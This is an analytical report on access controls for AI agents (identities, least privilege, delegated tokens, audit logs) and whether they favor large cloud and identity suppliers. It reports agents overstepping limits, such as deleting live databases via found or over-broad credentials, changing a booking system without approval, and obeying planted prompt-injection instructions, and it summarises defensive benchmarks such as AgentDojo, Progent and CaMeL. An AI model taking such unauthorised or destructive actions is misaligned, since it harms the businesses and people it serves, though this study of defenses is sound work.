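# Does safe deployment of AI agents favor the large cloud and identity companies?

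## What an agent's access controls are and who supplies them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems to carry out a task. While a chatbot only writes an answer, an agent can find an overdue invoice in a mailbox, look up the order in the accounts and book the payment. In a 2026 survey of more than 500 security professionals by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 74% of organizations were using agents or automations that need credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*.

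An agent that acts in a company's systems needs access to them, and someone has to decide how much access to give it and then check what it did. Large cloud and identity companies have long sold tools for managing human staff's access this way, and now sell them for agents too. If no sensible company runs agents without such tools, the demand for safety could itself push customers towards a few suppliers, though it might not.

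### Why an agent should not have a person's login

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's own login. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a survey report for the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, found that 31% of organizations let agents run under a human user's identity and 43% let them use shared accounts (respondents could give several answers). An employee's login usually gives access to far more than any one task requires. Employees mostly do no harm with the extra access, because they know what is off limits and what will happen to them if they ignore that. An agent with the same login can use all of that access within seconds.

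Sometimes an agent does damage by mistake. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent working on a test environment at PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and backups in April 2026. The agent had found a credential in an unrelated file. Gizmochina reported that someone had created the credential for a narrow job, something like managing web domains, but that it carried almost unlimited rights. Railway, the cloud host, recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway had safeguards against accidental deletion, but Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog that it had built them largely into the screens people click through, while agents tend to send commands through the programming interface. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells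 data security products, and its count can't give an accident rate without the number of agents in use, so it shows only that PocketOS was not an isolated case.

An agent can also be tricked by what it reads. Its instructions and its working material both reach the model as text, so it may treat a sentence planted in an email as an order, which is known as prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a phishing email that gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. In another of its scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write anywhere in the file system. An insider with no special rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider could not have deleted those logs himself,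 so he used the agent's rights to do it. The agencies think filtering what the agent reads helps only partly, which is why so much of their guidance concerns limits outside the model.

Some agents do more than the user asked. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an assistant that someone was using to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back.

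Instructing an agent not to do something is weak protection if its credentials still allow it. Fortune (2025) described how an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on all changes. The agent could still write to the database during the freeze. If its credentials had been read-only, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

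### The three controls, in one firm

The examples from here on use one invented firm with 2,000 employees and 300 agents. Its mail and documents are in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office suite, and its ledger and business data are on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. One agent handles invoices. It reads what suppliers send, compares each invoice with the order in the ledger and drafts a payment, which a person in accounts approves.

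The invoice agent needs its own identity, meaning an account it doesn't share with anyone in the accounts department, so that the firm can switch the agent off without locking an employee out. Only 36% of the organizations in Baron's survey gave agents a dedicated identity. An identity provider is a service that handles authentication, which means it establishes which person or program is making a request and confirms that identity to other services. Employees know identity providers from single sign-on, where they log in once and many services accept that login for the rest of the day.

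The second control is permissions. Authorization means deciding what a requester may do, and the firm sets this out in access policies, which are written rules about which identity may do what to which resource, under which conditions. For example, the invoice agent may read the invoices mailbox and draft payments, but it may not approve a payment or open the payroll. The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The agent carries an access token, a short-lived digital credential that specifies what its holder may do. When the agent works on someone's behalf, the firm wants delegation, in which the person passes a limited part of their authority to the agent in a form that others can check.

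Least privilege is hard to apply to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. An accounts clerk's access can be based on a job description, but an agent that plans its own steps may need a file that nobody thought of. This makes it tempting to grant too much access, and 74% of Baron's respondents agreed that agents often receive more than their tasks require.

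The last control is the audit log, a protected record of who did what, when and under whose authority. If a supplier receives the same payment twice, the log should show which agent drafted the second payment, from which email, and which employee approved it. It can show this only if each action is recorded under the right identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, points out that when an agent acts under a user's login, its actions often look the same in the log as the user's own. Only 32% of Baron's respondents could tell agent actions from human ones very clearly. In another survey, from February 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 84% of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of agent behavior or access.

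Aembit sponsored the Baron survey, and Strata Identity commissioned the February one. Both companies sell access controls for agents, so a large measured gap is good for their business. The general finding is believable because government agencies with nothing to sell describe the same faults, but the exact percentages deserve less trust.

The controls limit the damage an agent can do and record its actions, but they don't improve its judgment. An invoice agent with permission to draft payments can still draft a foolish one.

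### Who could gain

The large cloud providers, AWS, Microsoft and Google, are the obvious candidates to supply these controls. Each runs a permission system for everything inside its own cloud, and any agent working there has to go through it. The example firm therefore has two such suppliers before it buys anything for its agents, because AWS controls access to its ledger and Microsoft controls access to its mail. Microsoft also runs an identity provider, Entra ID, which already holds the accounts of all 2,000 employees and now has a version for agents.

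Identity specialists sell access controls without selling cloud services. Okta and Ping Identity are identity providers that work across many other companies' services, and Okta now markets limits on access and accountability for agents, as Wilson (2026) reported in *Okta advances identity security for AI agents*. CyberArk is known for protecting administrators' accounts, the most powerful in a company. Palo Alto Networks (2026), a general security company, completed its purchase of CyberArk in February and called identity security a core pillar of its "platformization strategy", meaning the sale of many security products as one package. Techzine's *Palo Alto completes $25 billion acquisition of CyberArk* reported that the purchase also brought in more than 10,000 CyberArk customers. Palo Alto Networks said it would keep selling CyberArk's products separately while building their functions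 into the rest of its range. So it appears to expect identity controls to sell well as part of a larger package, though it may be wrong.

A different group of companies controls access to customers or to money. It includes card networks such as Visa and Mastercard, web security firms such as Cloudflare that filter automated traffic for websites, and large online shops such as Amazon. These companies may not sell the example firm any controls, but if the firm's agent tries to order office supplies on another company's website, they have a say in whether it can. South found that existing login standards work well for agents inside a single organization but poorly once an agent crosses into another. These companies' position may therefore be strongest when agents deal with other organizations, where there are few common rules.

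These companies' interests conflict. A change that strengthens Microsoft may well hurt Okta, and a card network could do well whichever of them wins. Newcomers such as Aembit want to take business from all of them. Whether safe deployment favors the incumbents may therefore depend on the kind of company.

### What "favor" could mean

Safe deployment favors the large cloud and identity companies only if it gives them an advantage over rivals. Rising sales of agent controls would be weak evidence of that, because the whole market is growing and a company can sell more every year while losing market share. The controls might give these companies an advantage in four ways.

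Access controls might cost a large incumbent less per customer, because writing the software and having auditors certify it costs about the same for a hundred customers as for a hundred thousand. If this advantage matters, small suppliers should be spending a large share of their revenue on certification or giving up and reselling a larger company's controls; otherwise, newcomers should be getting the same certificates at a price they can afford and still winning customers. The advantage also depends on who does the work. Of Baron's respondents, 23% put the engineering effort of setting up and maintaining credentials for a typical agent at one to three days and 20% at four to ten, while 32% didn't know. For 300 agents, the lower estimate comes to between 300 and 900 working days, and the higher one to between 1,200 and 3,000. The customer's own engineers do much of that work, so a larger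 supplier saves them time only if its product is easier to set up.

The same working days also matter when the firm wants to leave. A switching cost is what a customer must spend or lose to move to another supplier, and here it would include rewriting the access policies for 300 agents and keeping the old logs readable. This would look like a real barrier if engineers had to translate policies by hand, and if customers complained about a price rise but paid it. It would look like less of one if firms moved within weeks with their rules and records intact. A newcomer's product may be just as hard to leave, in which case the controls favor whichever supplier the customer used first. That is usually an incumbent, but agents are new enough that it could be a newcomer.

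Or the controls might lead customers of one product to take another from the same seller. Bundling means selling several products together, so that one of them has little or no separate price. The example firm already pays for Microsoft 365, and if agent controls come with it, a specialist has to persuade the firm to pay for something it already seems to have. Strong evidence of this effect would be firms that rate a rival's controls higher but take the bundled ones anyway, or bundled controls that work properly only with the seller's other products. Many firms paying extra for a specialist would be evidence against it. So would firms choosing the bundle because it is safer or less work, since the supplier would then have won on merit.

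Finally, the controls may gain value as more parties accept them, as payment cards do. Shoppers want a card that many shops accept, and shops have more reason to accept a card if many shoppers carry it. A business that serves two groups that need each other, and sets a price for each, is called a two-sided platform. Agent identities could work the same way if websites and shops recognized only those issued by a few large companies. They would then turn away a new issuer's agents even if its checks were equally strict. Even the largest issuer would lose this advantage if outside services accepted any credential that meets a published specification.

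A rival hypothesis to all four is that agent controls become a cheap commodity, with many suppliers selling much the same thing at a price near cost and customers mixing them as they like. This is a serious possibility because most of the parts exist as open standards, which are published specifications that any supplier may implement. Booth and colleagues list several that could be used for agents, including OAuth for granting access and SCIM for creating and removing accounts. These parts have not yet been fully combined. NIST received over 600 formal responses to the concept paper, and its demonstration project was still being planned in November 2026, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). A year earlier, South found that suppliers' agent identity systems worked together only to a limited extent and warned of a drift towards proprietary ones.

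In November 2026 Okta announced that its agent product would work with identities that customers keep at other providers, including Ping and Oracle, if those providers support a protocol named Cross App Access, according to *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026) from the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch. The commodity hypothesis may be coming true for identity storage. But Okta wants to charge for its agent controls, which customers can buy more easily if they don't have to replace their identity provider.

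Price alone doesn't show whether agent controls are a commodity or part of a bundle. If the example firm pays nothing extra for its controls in 2028, competition among twenty suppliers may have eliminated the charge, or Microsoft may have included the controls in a subscription the firm cannot do without. To distinguish the two, one would check whether independent suppliers are still in business and whether the free controls work as well on the firm's ledger at AWS as on its mail.

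## How a controlled agent request works and what it prevents

Another of the example firm's agents handles expenses. Maria, who works in sales, saves a $180 hotel receipt in Microsoft 365 and asks the agent to file it. The agent reads the receipt there and posts an entry to the ledger on AWS. Even this small task crosses from one large company's permission system into another's, and someone has to supply a component for each step.

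### From the receipt to the ledger

Before the agent can do anything, the firm registers it with its identity provider. In Entra ID, administrators create each agent's identity from a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. The record can include a sponsor, the person or group responsible for the agent, whom the security team contacts after an incident. Because every expense agent comes from the same blueprint, an administrator can restrict or disable all of them at once. But permissions granted to a blueprint also pass to its agents, according to Microsoft's page on blueprints, so one careless grant affects all of them.

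A firm that skips registration soon has agents that nobody remembers creating. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million company accounts belonging to programs of all kinds. The analysis found 144 such accounts for every human account.

The agent then has to prove which program it is. It can't type a password or answer a text message, so it usually uses a secret key stored in a file. The PocketOS agent got a credential it should never have had from such a file. Entra ID keeps the keys on the blueprint, which requests tokens for its agents, so the agent's own identity has no secret key.

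SPIFFE, a set of open specifications for identifying running programs, offers another way to do this. The program asks a local service for its identity. The service checks what the program is and issues a signed document containing the program's ID, with short-lived keys that the service replaces automatically. According to SPIFFE's documentation, the program needs no secret to make this request, so none has to be stored in a file. The open-source software SPIRE issues these documents, and SPIFFE also lists commercial issuers, including Google Cloud, Red Hat and specialists such as Teleport and Cofide. AWS accepts SPIFFE certificates through its service IAM Roles Anywhere, according to SPIFFE. The example firm can therefore prove to AWS which agent is calling without buying the identity documents from AWS or Microsoft.

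Otsuka and colleagues point out that the proof lets the recipient confirm which program is running, but not predict what the program will do next. The expense agent still presents a genuine certificate even if a planted instruction has taken it over.

A SPIFFE document holds only one ID, the program's, so AWS can identify the agent but not Maria. Maria gives the agent access through OAuth, the common standard for letting a program use someone's account without their password. She logs in with Entra ID, and she or an administrator consents to the agent reading her receipts and creating expense entries. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which South describes as the leading way to connect agents to tools, bases access on OAuth 2.1, the newer version. In late 2025, MCP did not yet specify how a tool's server should identify itself to the system behind it, and developers often wrote their own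 solution.

The consent can lead to either impersonation or delegation. *RFC 8693*, the internet standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes the two. If an agent impersonates Maria, the ledger cannot distinguish it from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the ledger can detect that it is acting for her.

The token that lets the agent read receipts shouldn't also open the ledger. The agent therefore goes to an authorization server, usually part of the identity provider, and requests a token for the ledger alone. It sends one token that represents Maria and another that represents itself, and it specifies which system it wants to reach and what it wants to do there. The server checks both tokens and returns a new one, which in simplified form looks like this:

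```
{
  "iss":   "example-firm-login",
  "aud":   "ledger",
  "sub":   "maria",
  "act":   { "sub": "expense-agent-7" },
  "scope": "create-expense-entry",
  "exp":   "10:05"
}
```

The lines give the token's issuer, the system where it is valid (its audience), the person whose authority it carries (its subject), the agent acting for her, the permitted action and the expiry time. The server typically signs the token so that the ledger can detect a change to any line.

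The "act" line can easily be left out. If the agent sends only Maria's token, the standard allows only impersonation, and the log will show Maria filing her own receipt. Even if the agent sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token includes the agent. Suppliers' documentation can be vague about this. Microsoft describes the agent identity as the actor on one page and the blueprint as the acting party on another. If the firm runs five expense agents from one blueprint, the blueprint's name won't show which of them filed the receipt.

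Microsoft's version of the exchange has several steps that are hard to implement, so the company recommends using its own software kits. A firm can therefore depend on its supplier's code even when it uses an open standard.

The ledger now has a valid request and has to decide whether to allow it. The firm's access policy, again simplified, might be:

```
allow   expense agents
to      create an entry
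in      the travel-expenses ledger
when    acting for a current employee
and     the amount is at most $500
deny    everything else
```

The check allows Maria's $180 request but blocks an attempt to change last month's entries, even if text on the receipt prompted the attempt. Without it, an agent with a valid identity could do anything its account allows.

The company that hosts the data usually runs the check, so Microsoft controls access to the receipt and AWS controls access to the ledger. Checking a finer condition, such as the amount, may require the ledger's own software or a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that checks every call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that AWS, Microsoft and Google each have an established policy language, so a firm that moves to another cloud has to rewrite its rules.

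One check at login wouldn't be enough, because Maria's agent might log in without a problem at 10:00 and read a doctored receipt at 10:01. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for an authorization decision at every tool call, because the person who made the request, the program that chose the action and the system that holds the credentials may all be different.

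Both clouds record the request. The activity log for Microsoft 365 data lists a request from an agent identity as coming from an application, or from a user if the agent has a user account. Microsoft tells customers to combine this log with the sign-in log to find out which entries came from agents. To trace the full request, an investigator must also match Microsoft's records with those from the ledger's side, which works only if both identify Maria and the agent.

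Revocation, the last step, may not stop the agent immediately. Suppose the firm finds at 10:02 that the agent is misbehaving. An administrator can disable it in Entra ID, which stops it from getting new tokens. But Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging a token creates no lasting link between the old one and the new one. Cancelling Maria's original token therefore doesn't automatically cancel the one for the ledger, which may keep working until 10:05. The practical remedy is to issue tokens that expire quickly. A sample token in the standard lasts one minute.

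| Step | Open standard | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | SCIM, for creating and removing accounts | Identity provider, such as Entra ID or Okta |
| Authentication | OAuth; SPIFFE | Identity provider, or a SPIFFE issuer such as SPIRE |
| Delegation by the employee | OAuth 2.1 | Identity provider |
| Token exchange | RFC 8693 | Identity provider |
| Policy check | Each large cloud has its own policy language | Host of the data, or a gateway |
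| Logging | Formats differ between suppliers | Every system that handles the request |
| Revocation | RFC 8693 leaves cancellation of exchanged tokens to the supplier | Identity provider, and the host for tokens already in use |

Open standards are strongest for identifying who is making a request. They are less developed for deciding on, recording and stopping requests, and the company that hosts the data does much of that work.

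### Other companies and chains of agents

Maria's request stays within one firm. Control gets harder if the hotel's invoice is missing and the expense agent asks a travel agency's agent to find it, and that agent then asks one at the hotel.

The hotel has no particular reason to trust a token from Maria's employer. In Entra ID, a tenant is one customer's section of the service, and an agent identity can get tokens only within the tenant that created it. A software company can publish a blueprint to many tenants, but each tenant creates its own local agents. Organizations also lack a shared way to describe who acts for whom. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, McGuinness (2026) proposes one because the existing specifications supply the parts but no consistent way to combine them.

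The "act" line can hold a chain, with each earlier agent nested inside the later one. But Jones and colleagues made the earlier entries informational only, and a recipient must not use them to decide on access. So if the hotel distrusts the travel agency's agent, and that agent is in the middle of the chain, the hotel may not refuse access for that reason under the standard. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), who work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase and other companies, point out in their draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that no interoperable rules exist for preserving or validating such a chain. They propose six formats, some of which disclose only part of the chain. A travel agency may well prefer not to show a hotel which subcontractors it uses, but the hotel wants to know, so I doubt that one format will suit both.

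Each agent in the chain should also receive less authority than the one before it. Ibrahim and Li (2026) explain in *Overlaying Governance* that tokens handle this badly because their contents are fixed when they are issued, while an agent may come up with an action that nobody listed. They instead store delegations in a database that the system checks at each request. A user could then let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, and an agent further down the chain could receive only narrower authority. They built this system on the open-source software OpenFGA.

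A request can also become outdated before it is carried out. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a sub-agent can carry on after the agent above it has changed its plan. A message can also wait in a queue until after someone has withdrawn approval for it. Checking the first call doesn't prevent either problem. Asking a person every time isn't a good answer, because South expects users to face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex.

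Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidance documents and rated only SPIFFE and the closely related WIMSE as ready for production. Both cover identity but not authorization.

### Whether the controls stop attacks

Much of the evidence on what these controls prevent comes from AgentDojo, a test environment with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office and chat software. Researchers plant instructions in the material the agent reads and count how often it carries them out. They also count how many of the ordinary tasks it still completes, because a control that blocked everything would be secure but would leave the agent unable to do its work.

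Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, is similar to the access policy above. Its rules name a tool and limit how the agent may use it, for instance by letting it post messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any tool call that doesn't match a rule. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. A separate logic program determines whether each change would narrow or widen the agent's permissions. Changes that narrow them take effect at once, while changes that widen them require approval. Even if a planted instruction misleads the model into proposing wider permissions, the logic program still identifies the change as widening, so it still requires approval.

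Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Shi and colleagues got these results while automatically approving every request for wider permissions, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so South's worry about endless requests looks less serious, at least for tasks this short. Most of the failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

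CaMeL splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a fixed program of steps. The other reads the untrusted material but has no tools. An instruction planted in that material can change what goes into a step, such as the wording of a summary, but it can't add a step.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds when agents give work to other agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialized agents under a coordinator and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Every attack that still worked did so when one agent passed work to another. The first agent correctly treated some text as untrusted but then included it in its message to the second, which treated the whole message as instructions.

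Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that protecting each agent separately can't guarantee the safety of the group, so this isn't a bug in one implementation. The proof assumes that users may make any ordinary request that feeds one tool's result into another. If an agent with an untrusted source has another agent below it, some request will lead it to pass what it read to that agent. If it has only an agent above it, that agent can receive the text and send it back down as an instruction. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and it stopped all the attacks.

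With this protection, agents complete fewer tasks. On a different set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. On the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the total drop was about 14 points, or one task in seven.

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler gateway on AgentDojo, using two fixed rules. Anything the agent sends, such as a payment or an email, must go to a recipient that appears in the user's request or the organization's directory, and risky actions such as deletion need a matching word in the request. The gateway blocked 88.9% of the attacks that required a harmful action and left 91 of the 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. It blocked 99% in banking but only 66% in travel. The test replayed recorded tool calls instead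 of running a live model, so it doesn't show how an agent would respond to a refusal.

Ali and colleagues also added controls one at a time, using synthetic requests. Ordinary permissions by job role stopped 70.5% of the attacks. A rule confining each requester to its own organization's data raised this to 74.3%, a fuller policy to 76.7%, and checks on signed credentials to 77.5%. The totals mean little because the same team wrote both the attacks and the rules, but the increases are more informative. Most of the external policy's gain came from the organization rule, which any well-kept access list already contains. The signature checks added less than one point, but they caught forged credentials that every other rule had let through.

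The fuller policy refused about 4% of legitimate requests. It included a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined signs of planted instructions with the user's behavior, the sensitivity of the data and the trust placed in the delegation. In one set of 2,000 requests, lowering the cutoff from 75 to 60 would have stopped 92 more attacks and refused 77 more legitimate requests. That might be a good trade for an agent that makes payments, but it surely isn't for one that books meeting rooms.

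*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports tests on 609 combinations of task and attack. The researchers inserted the malicious call themselves, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent. Limits on delegated authority stopped all but 18 of the attacks. In four of those 18, the policy lacked the rule it needed, so the outcome depended on whoever wrote the policy.

The benefit may shrink as models improve. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a small test with 20 attack cases per setting, two current models resisted the attack without any control. Adding a strict list of approved payees cut completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL either, and most of the 12.9% average came from the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this does not make newer models immune, since attackers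 who adapt their methods to the model have had some success against every frontier model in a large trial.

I think the premise holds, with a qualification. Permission controls clearly reduce successful attacks on models that are easy to trick. For the newest models, they are more of a precaution, and they cause some tasks to fail. But AgentDojo tests only planted instructions, so it leaves out accidents like those at PocketOS and Replit. Such accidents are part of the case for narrow permissions, however well a model resists attack.

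### Harms that permissions let through

If Maria submits a forged receipt for $180, a false entry goes into the ledger because the agent has a valid identity and token and the amount is under the limit.

The attacks that got past the gateway of Ali and colleagues were of this kind. In one, the agent sent a malicious link to a real colleague whose address was in the directory. In others, it wrote a hotel review or created a calendar event, which it had permission to do. Attacks that planted false information in an agent's stored memory were even harder to stop, and 58% of these synthetic attacks succeeded with every layer switched on. That figure reflects gaps in the rules and doesn't estimate how often such attacks would work in practice.

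Some attacks never involve a forbidden call. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that change only what the agent writes, but a misleading summary could persuade Maria to approve something herself. Many small permitted actions can also add up to a large one. Thirty entries of $490 each would pass the firm's policy, and Surapani and colleagues list limiting this accumulation among the main unsolved problems. If someone steals the key that signs the tokens, forged tokens will pass every token check.

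### What the controls need to run on

None of the tested controls needed a large platform. Ali and colleagues ran theirs in Python on one Apple computer, where the full set of checks typically took about a tenth of a millisecond per request, excluding network delays. Progent works either as a library that developers add with a few lines of code or as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools. Shi and colleagues used it with agent software from several developers, including OpenAI's development kit and the OpenHands agent. A small company could sell something similar, and the example firm's engineers could perhaps build it themselves.

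These experiments assume that every call passes through the control. In Ali and colleagues' design, the agent holds no credentials for its tools, and the gateway attaches them only after approving a call. Progent's proxy, however, doesn't cover tools built into the agent. The software for checking requests seems cheap and portable, but an independent supplier has to get agents' calls routed through its control, while the cloud providers already own one that agents can't avoid. Ali and colleagues also assumed that the information about identity, role and organization was correct, and in a real firm that information comes largely from the identity provider.

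Most firms haven't taken the first step of giving their agents their own identities. The best available figure is probably still from Baron's survey, which allowed for firms that handle different agents in different ways and found that 36% had dedicated agent identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite a lower figure from an outside source, which found that 21.9% of organizations treated agents as independent identities and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. The questions differ, so the gap between 22% and 36% isn't evidence of a trend. For firms that have yet to take this step, the easiest supplier to ask will be the one that already holds their employees' accounts.

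## Fixed costs of building and certifying the controls

The supplier that already holds the employees' accounts may also have the lowest costs, because it can spread the expense of writing software and passing audits over more customers. Let F be what a supplier spends on such things each year, n the number of users it serves and c the small extra cost of serving one more. Then:

```
cost per user = F/n + c
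```

If F is $5 million a year, then on top of c, an incumbent with 10 million users pays $0.50 per user and an entrant with 50,000 users pays $100. If the entrant can cut its F to $200,000 by using open-source or rented components, it pays $4 per user on top of c.

These figures are invented, but they show how quickly an entrant's disadvantage shrinks as it grows. An entrant that builds everything itself and reaches a million users pays $5 per user, only $4.50 more than the incumbent. Fixed costs can therefore keep out a supplier with a few dozen customers, but they give Microsoft little protection from an established specialist such as Okta.

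The hard part for an entrant is staying in business until then. If customers pay $60 a year per user and c is $10, each user contributes $50 a year towards F. An entrant that builds everything itself needs 100,000 users to cover its costs, which is equivalent to 50 customers the size of the example firm. An entrant that uses ready-made components needs 4,000 users, or two such customers.

F also differs between suppliers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority asked cloud companies whether a wide product range saves them money. According to its *Competitive landscape working paper* (2024), one company answered that its product teams share services for logging, billing and authentication, so they don't have to build these for each new product. Such a company could add agent controls for much less than $5 million. But another said that each new service has to work with all the existing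 ones, which adds complexity.

Large companies can also raise F for everyone by improving their products. One told the CMA that it had spent $27 billion on cloud research and development in its 2023 financial year, and that it needed such spending to win and keep customers. The CMA's provisional view was that newcomers could enter without spending heavily on research but might struggle to remain competitive. Building a policy checker doesn't take $27 billion, but the same thing could happen on a smaller scale if customers come to expect constant updates against new attacks.

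### What suppliers have to pay for

Large customers usually want an outside auditor to check a supplier before they trust it with their data. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on how a service company protects customer data, and ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The cost of getting a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certification depends far more on the supplier's systems than on how many customers it has.

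FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, has traditionally demanded more. The older route, known as Rev5, involves a long written security plan, manual review of the evidence and a federal agency as sponsor, according to *FedRAMP 20x*, a page from A-LIGN, a company that carries out such assessments. Finding a sponsor is especially hard for a newcomer, which has to interest a federal customer before it has the approval that federal customers want.

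The program has since become faster. In July 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported more than 100 approvals in six months and the first pilot approvals under 20x, a new route that relies on automated checks. By the end of September, FedRAMP (2025) had cleared its Rev5 backlog and cut final reviews to under 30 days. The review time doesn't include the time a supplier spends preparing, and reliable figures for the total cost are hard to find. FedRAMP asked for comments on the effects of collecting and sharing cost information, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process*.

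The reform's main effect may be on when suppliers have to pay. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set August 2026 as the opening date for 20x Classes A, B and C. Secureframe's *FedRAMP 20x Roadmap* (2026) describes Class A as a time-limited entry level and Classes B, C and D as replacements for the old Low, Moderate and High levels. FedRAMP (2026) wants suppliers to increase their investment as agencies show interest, so a newcomer can delay part of F until it has customers to help pay for it. FedRAMP scheduled only a pilot of Class D, the most demanding level, for October 2026 to March 2027, which leaves companies that already hold a High approval with an advantage for now.

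Staff can cost more than an entrant expects. Someone has to be available at all hours in case a customer's signing key leaks. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least four full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. At an assumed $150,000 each, five employees cost $750,000 a year, or $15 per user for the entrant with 50,000 users. The entrant with an F of $200,000 can't afford this team, so it has to rent the service or have its engineers take turns on call.

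Log storage belongs mostly in c, because busier agents produce more entries. But designing the logs and proving that they are complete are fixed costs, and the EU's AI Act will make this work a legal duty for some systems. A high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The system's provider and the organizations that use it must each keep the logs under their own control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, for providers; European Commission, *Article 26*, for organizations that use the system).

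Maria's expense agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants probably is. The duties for listed uses such as hiring start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates after delays to technical standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without a standard, each supplier has to work out what is enough to comply, and a large legal department can do that once for millions of users. The same regulation simplifies documentation for smaller companies, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes.

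These duties also create customers for companies that sell the controls. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published before the postponement by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed proof of log retention among the things that smaller users of AI tend to lack. A supplier could store the logs for them and produce that proof.

It is uncertain how much these costs keep newcomers out. No cloud provider told the CMA that regulation was a particular barrier to entry, and most couldn't work out what compliance cost them. That is some evidence against a large effect, but these companies were already in the market. The CMA did conclude that economies of scale create material barriers in cloud computing. But much of the advantage of scale comes from servers, networks and bulk discounts, and a company that sells only access controls can rent its computing.

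### Market concentration after the GDPR

Agent controls are too new for anyone to have tracked their effect on market shares over several years. The nearest precedent is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on 25 May 2018. Websites rely on outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors and play videos. These suppliers often handle personal data, so under GDPR websites had to decide which suppliers were worth the legal risk.

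Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times, from just before the deadline until December 2018. Their software appeared to the websites as a visitor from France and recorded which suppliers each homepage contacted. To measure concentration, they squared each supplier's percentage share of these contacts and added the squares. On this index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten suppliers with equal shares score 1,000.

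Within a week, the average website was using 15% fewer suppliers, and the index had risen by 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose by 25%. Google and Facebook accounted for the overall rise, since the index fell by 6% without them. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google also lost customers, and the share of the websites using its visitor-counting service fell from 78% to 72%, but its rivals lost proportionally more.

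By the end of the year, the number of suppliers and the overall concentration index had returned to about where they started, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues put more weight on the first week than on the later months, because they had no clean control group and the use of outside suppliers was already growing before the law.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the deadline until six months after it. Their index rose much less, by 16 points from 951, or 1.7%. The two indexes aren't directly comparable, because Johnson and colleagues counted Google's products separately while Peukert and colleagues combined them. But Google's total share also rose more in the first study, from 28.8% to 31.9%, than in the second, where it rose by about 0.3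 percentage points from 29.7%. One likely reason is that the second study's main data came from computers in California, and websites had less need to change what they showed American visitors. The first study's figure was also measured at the peak, a week after the deadline.

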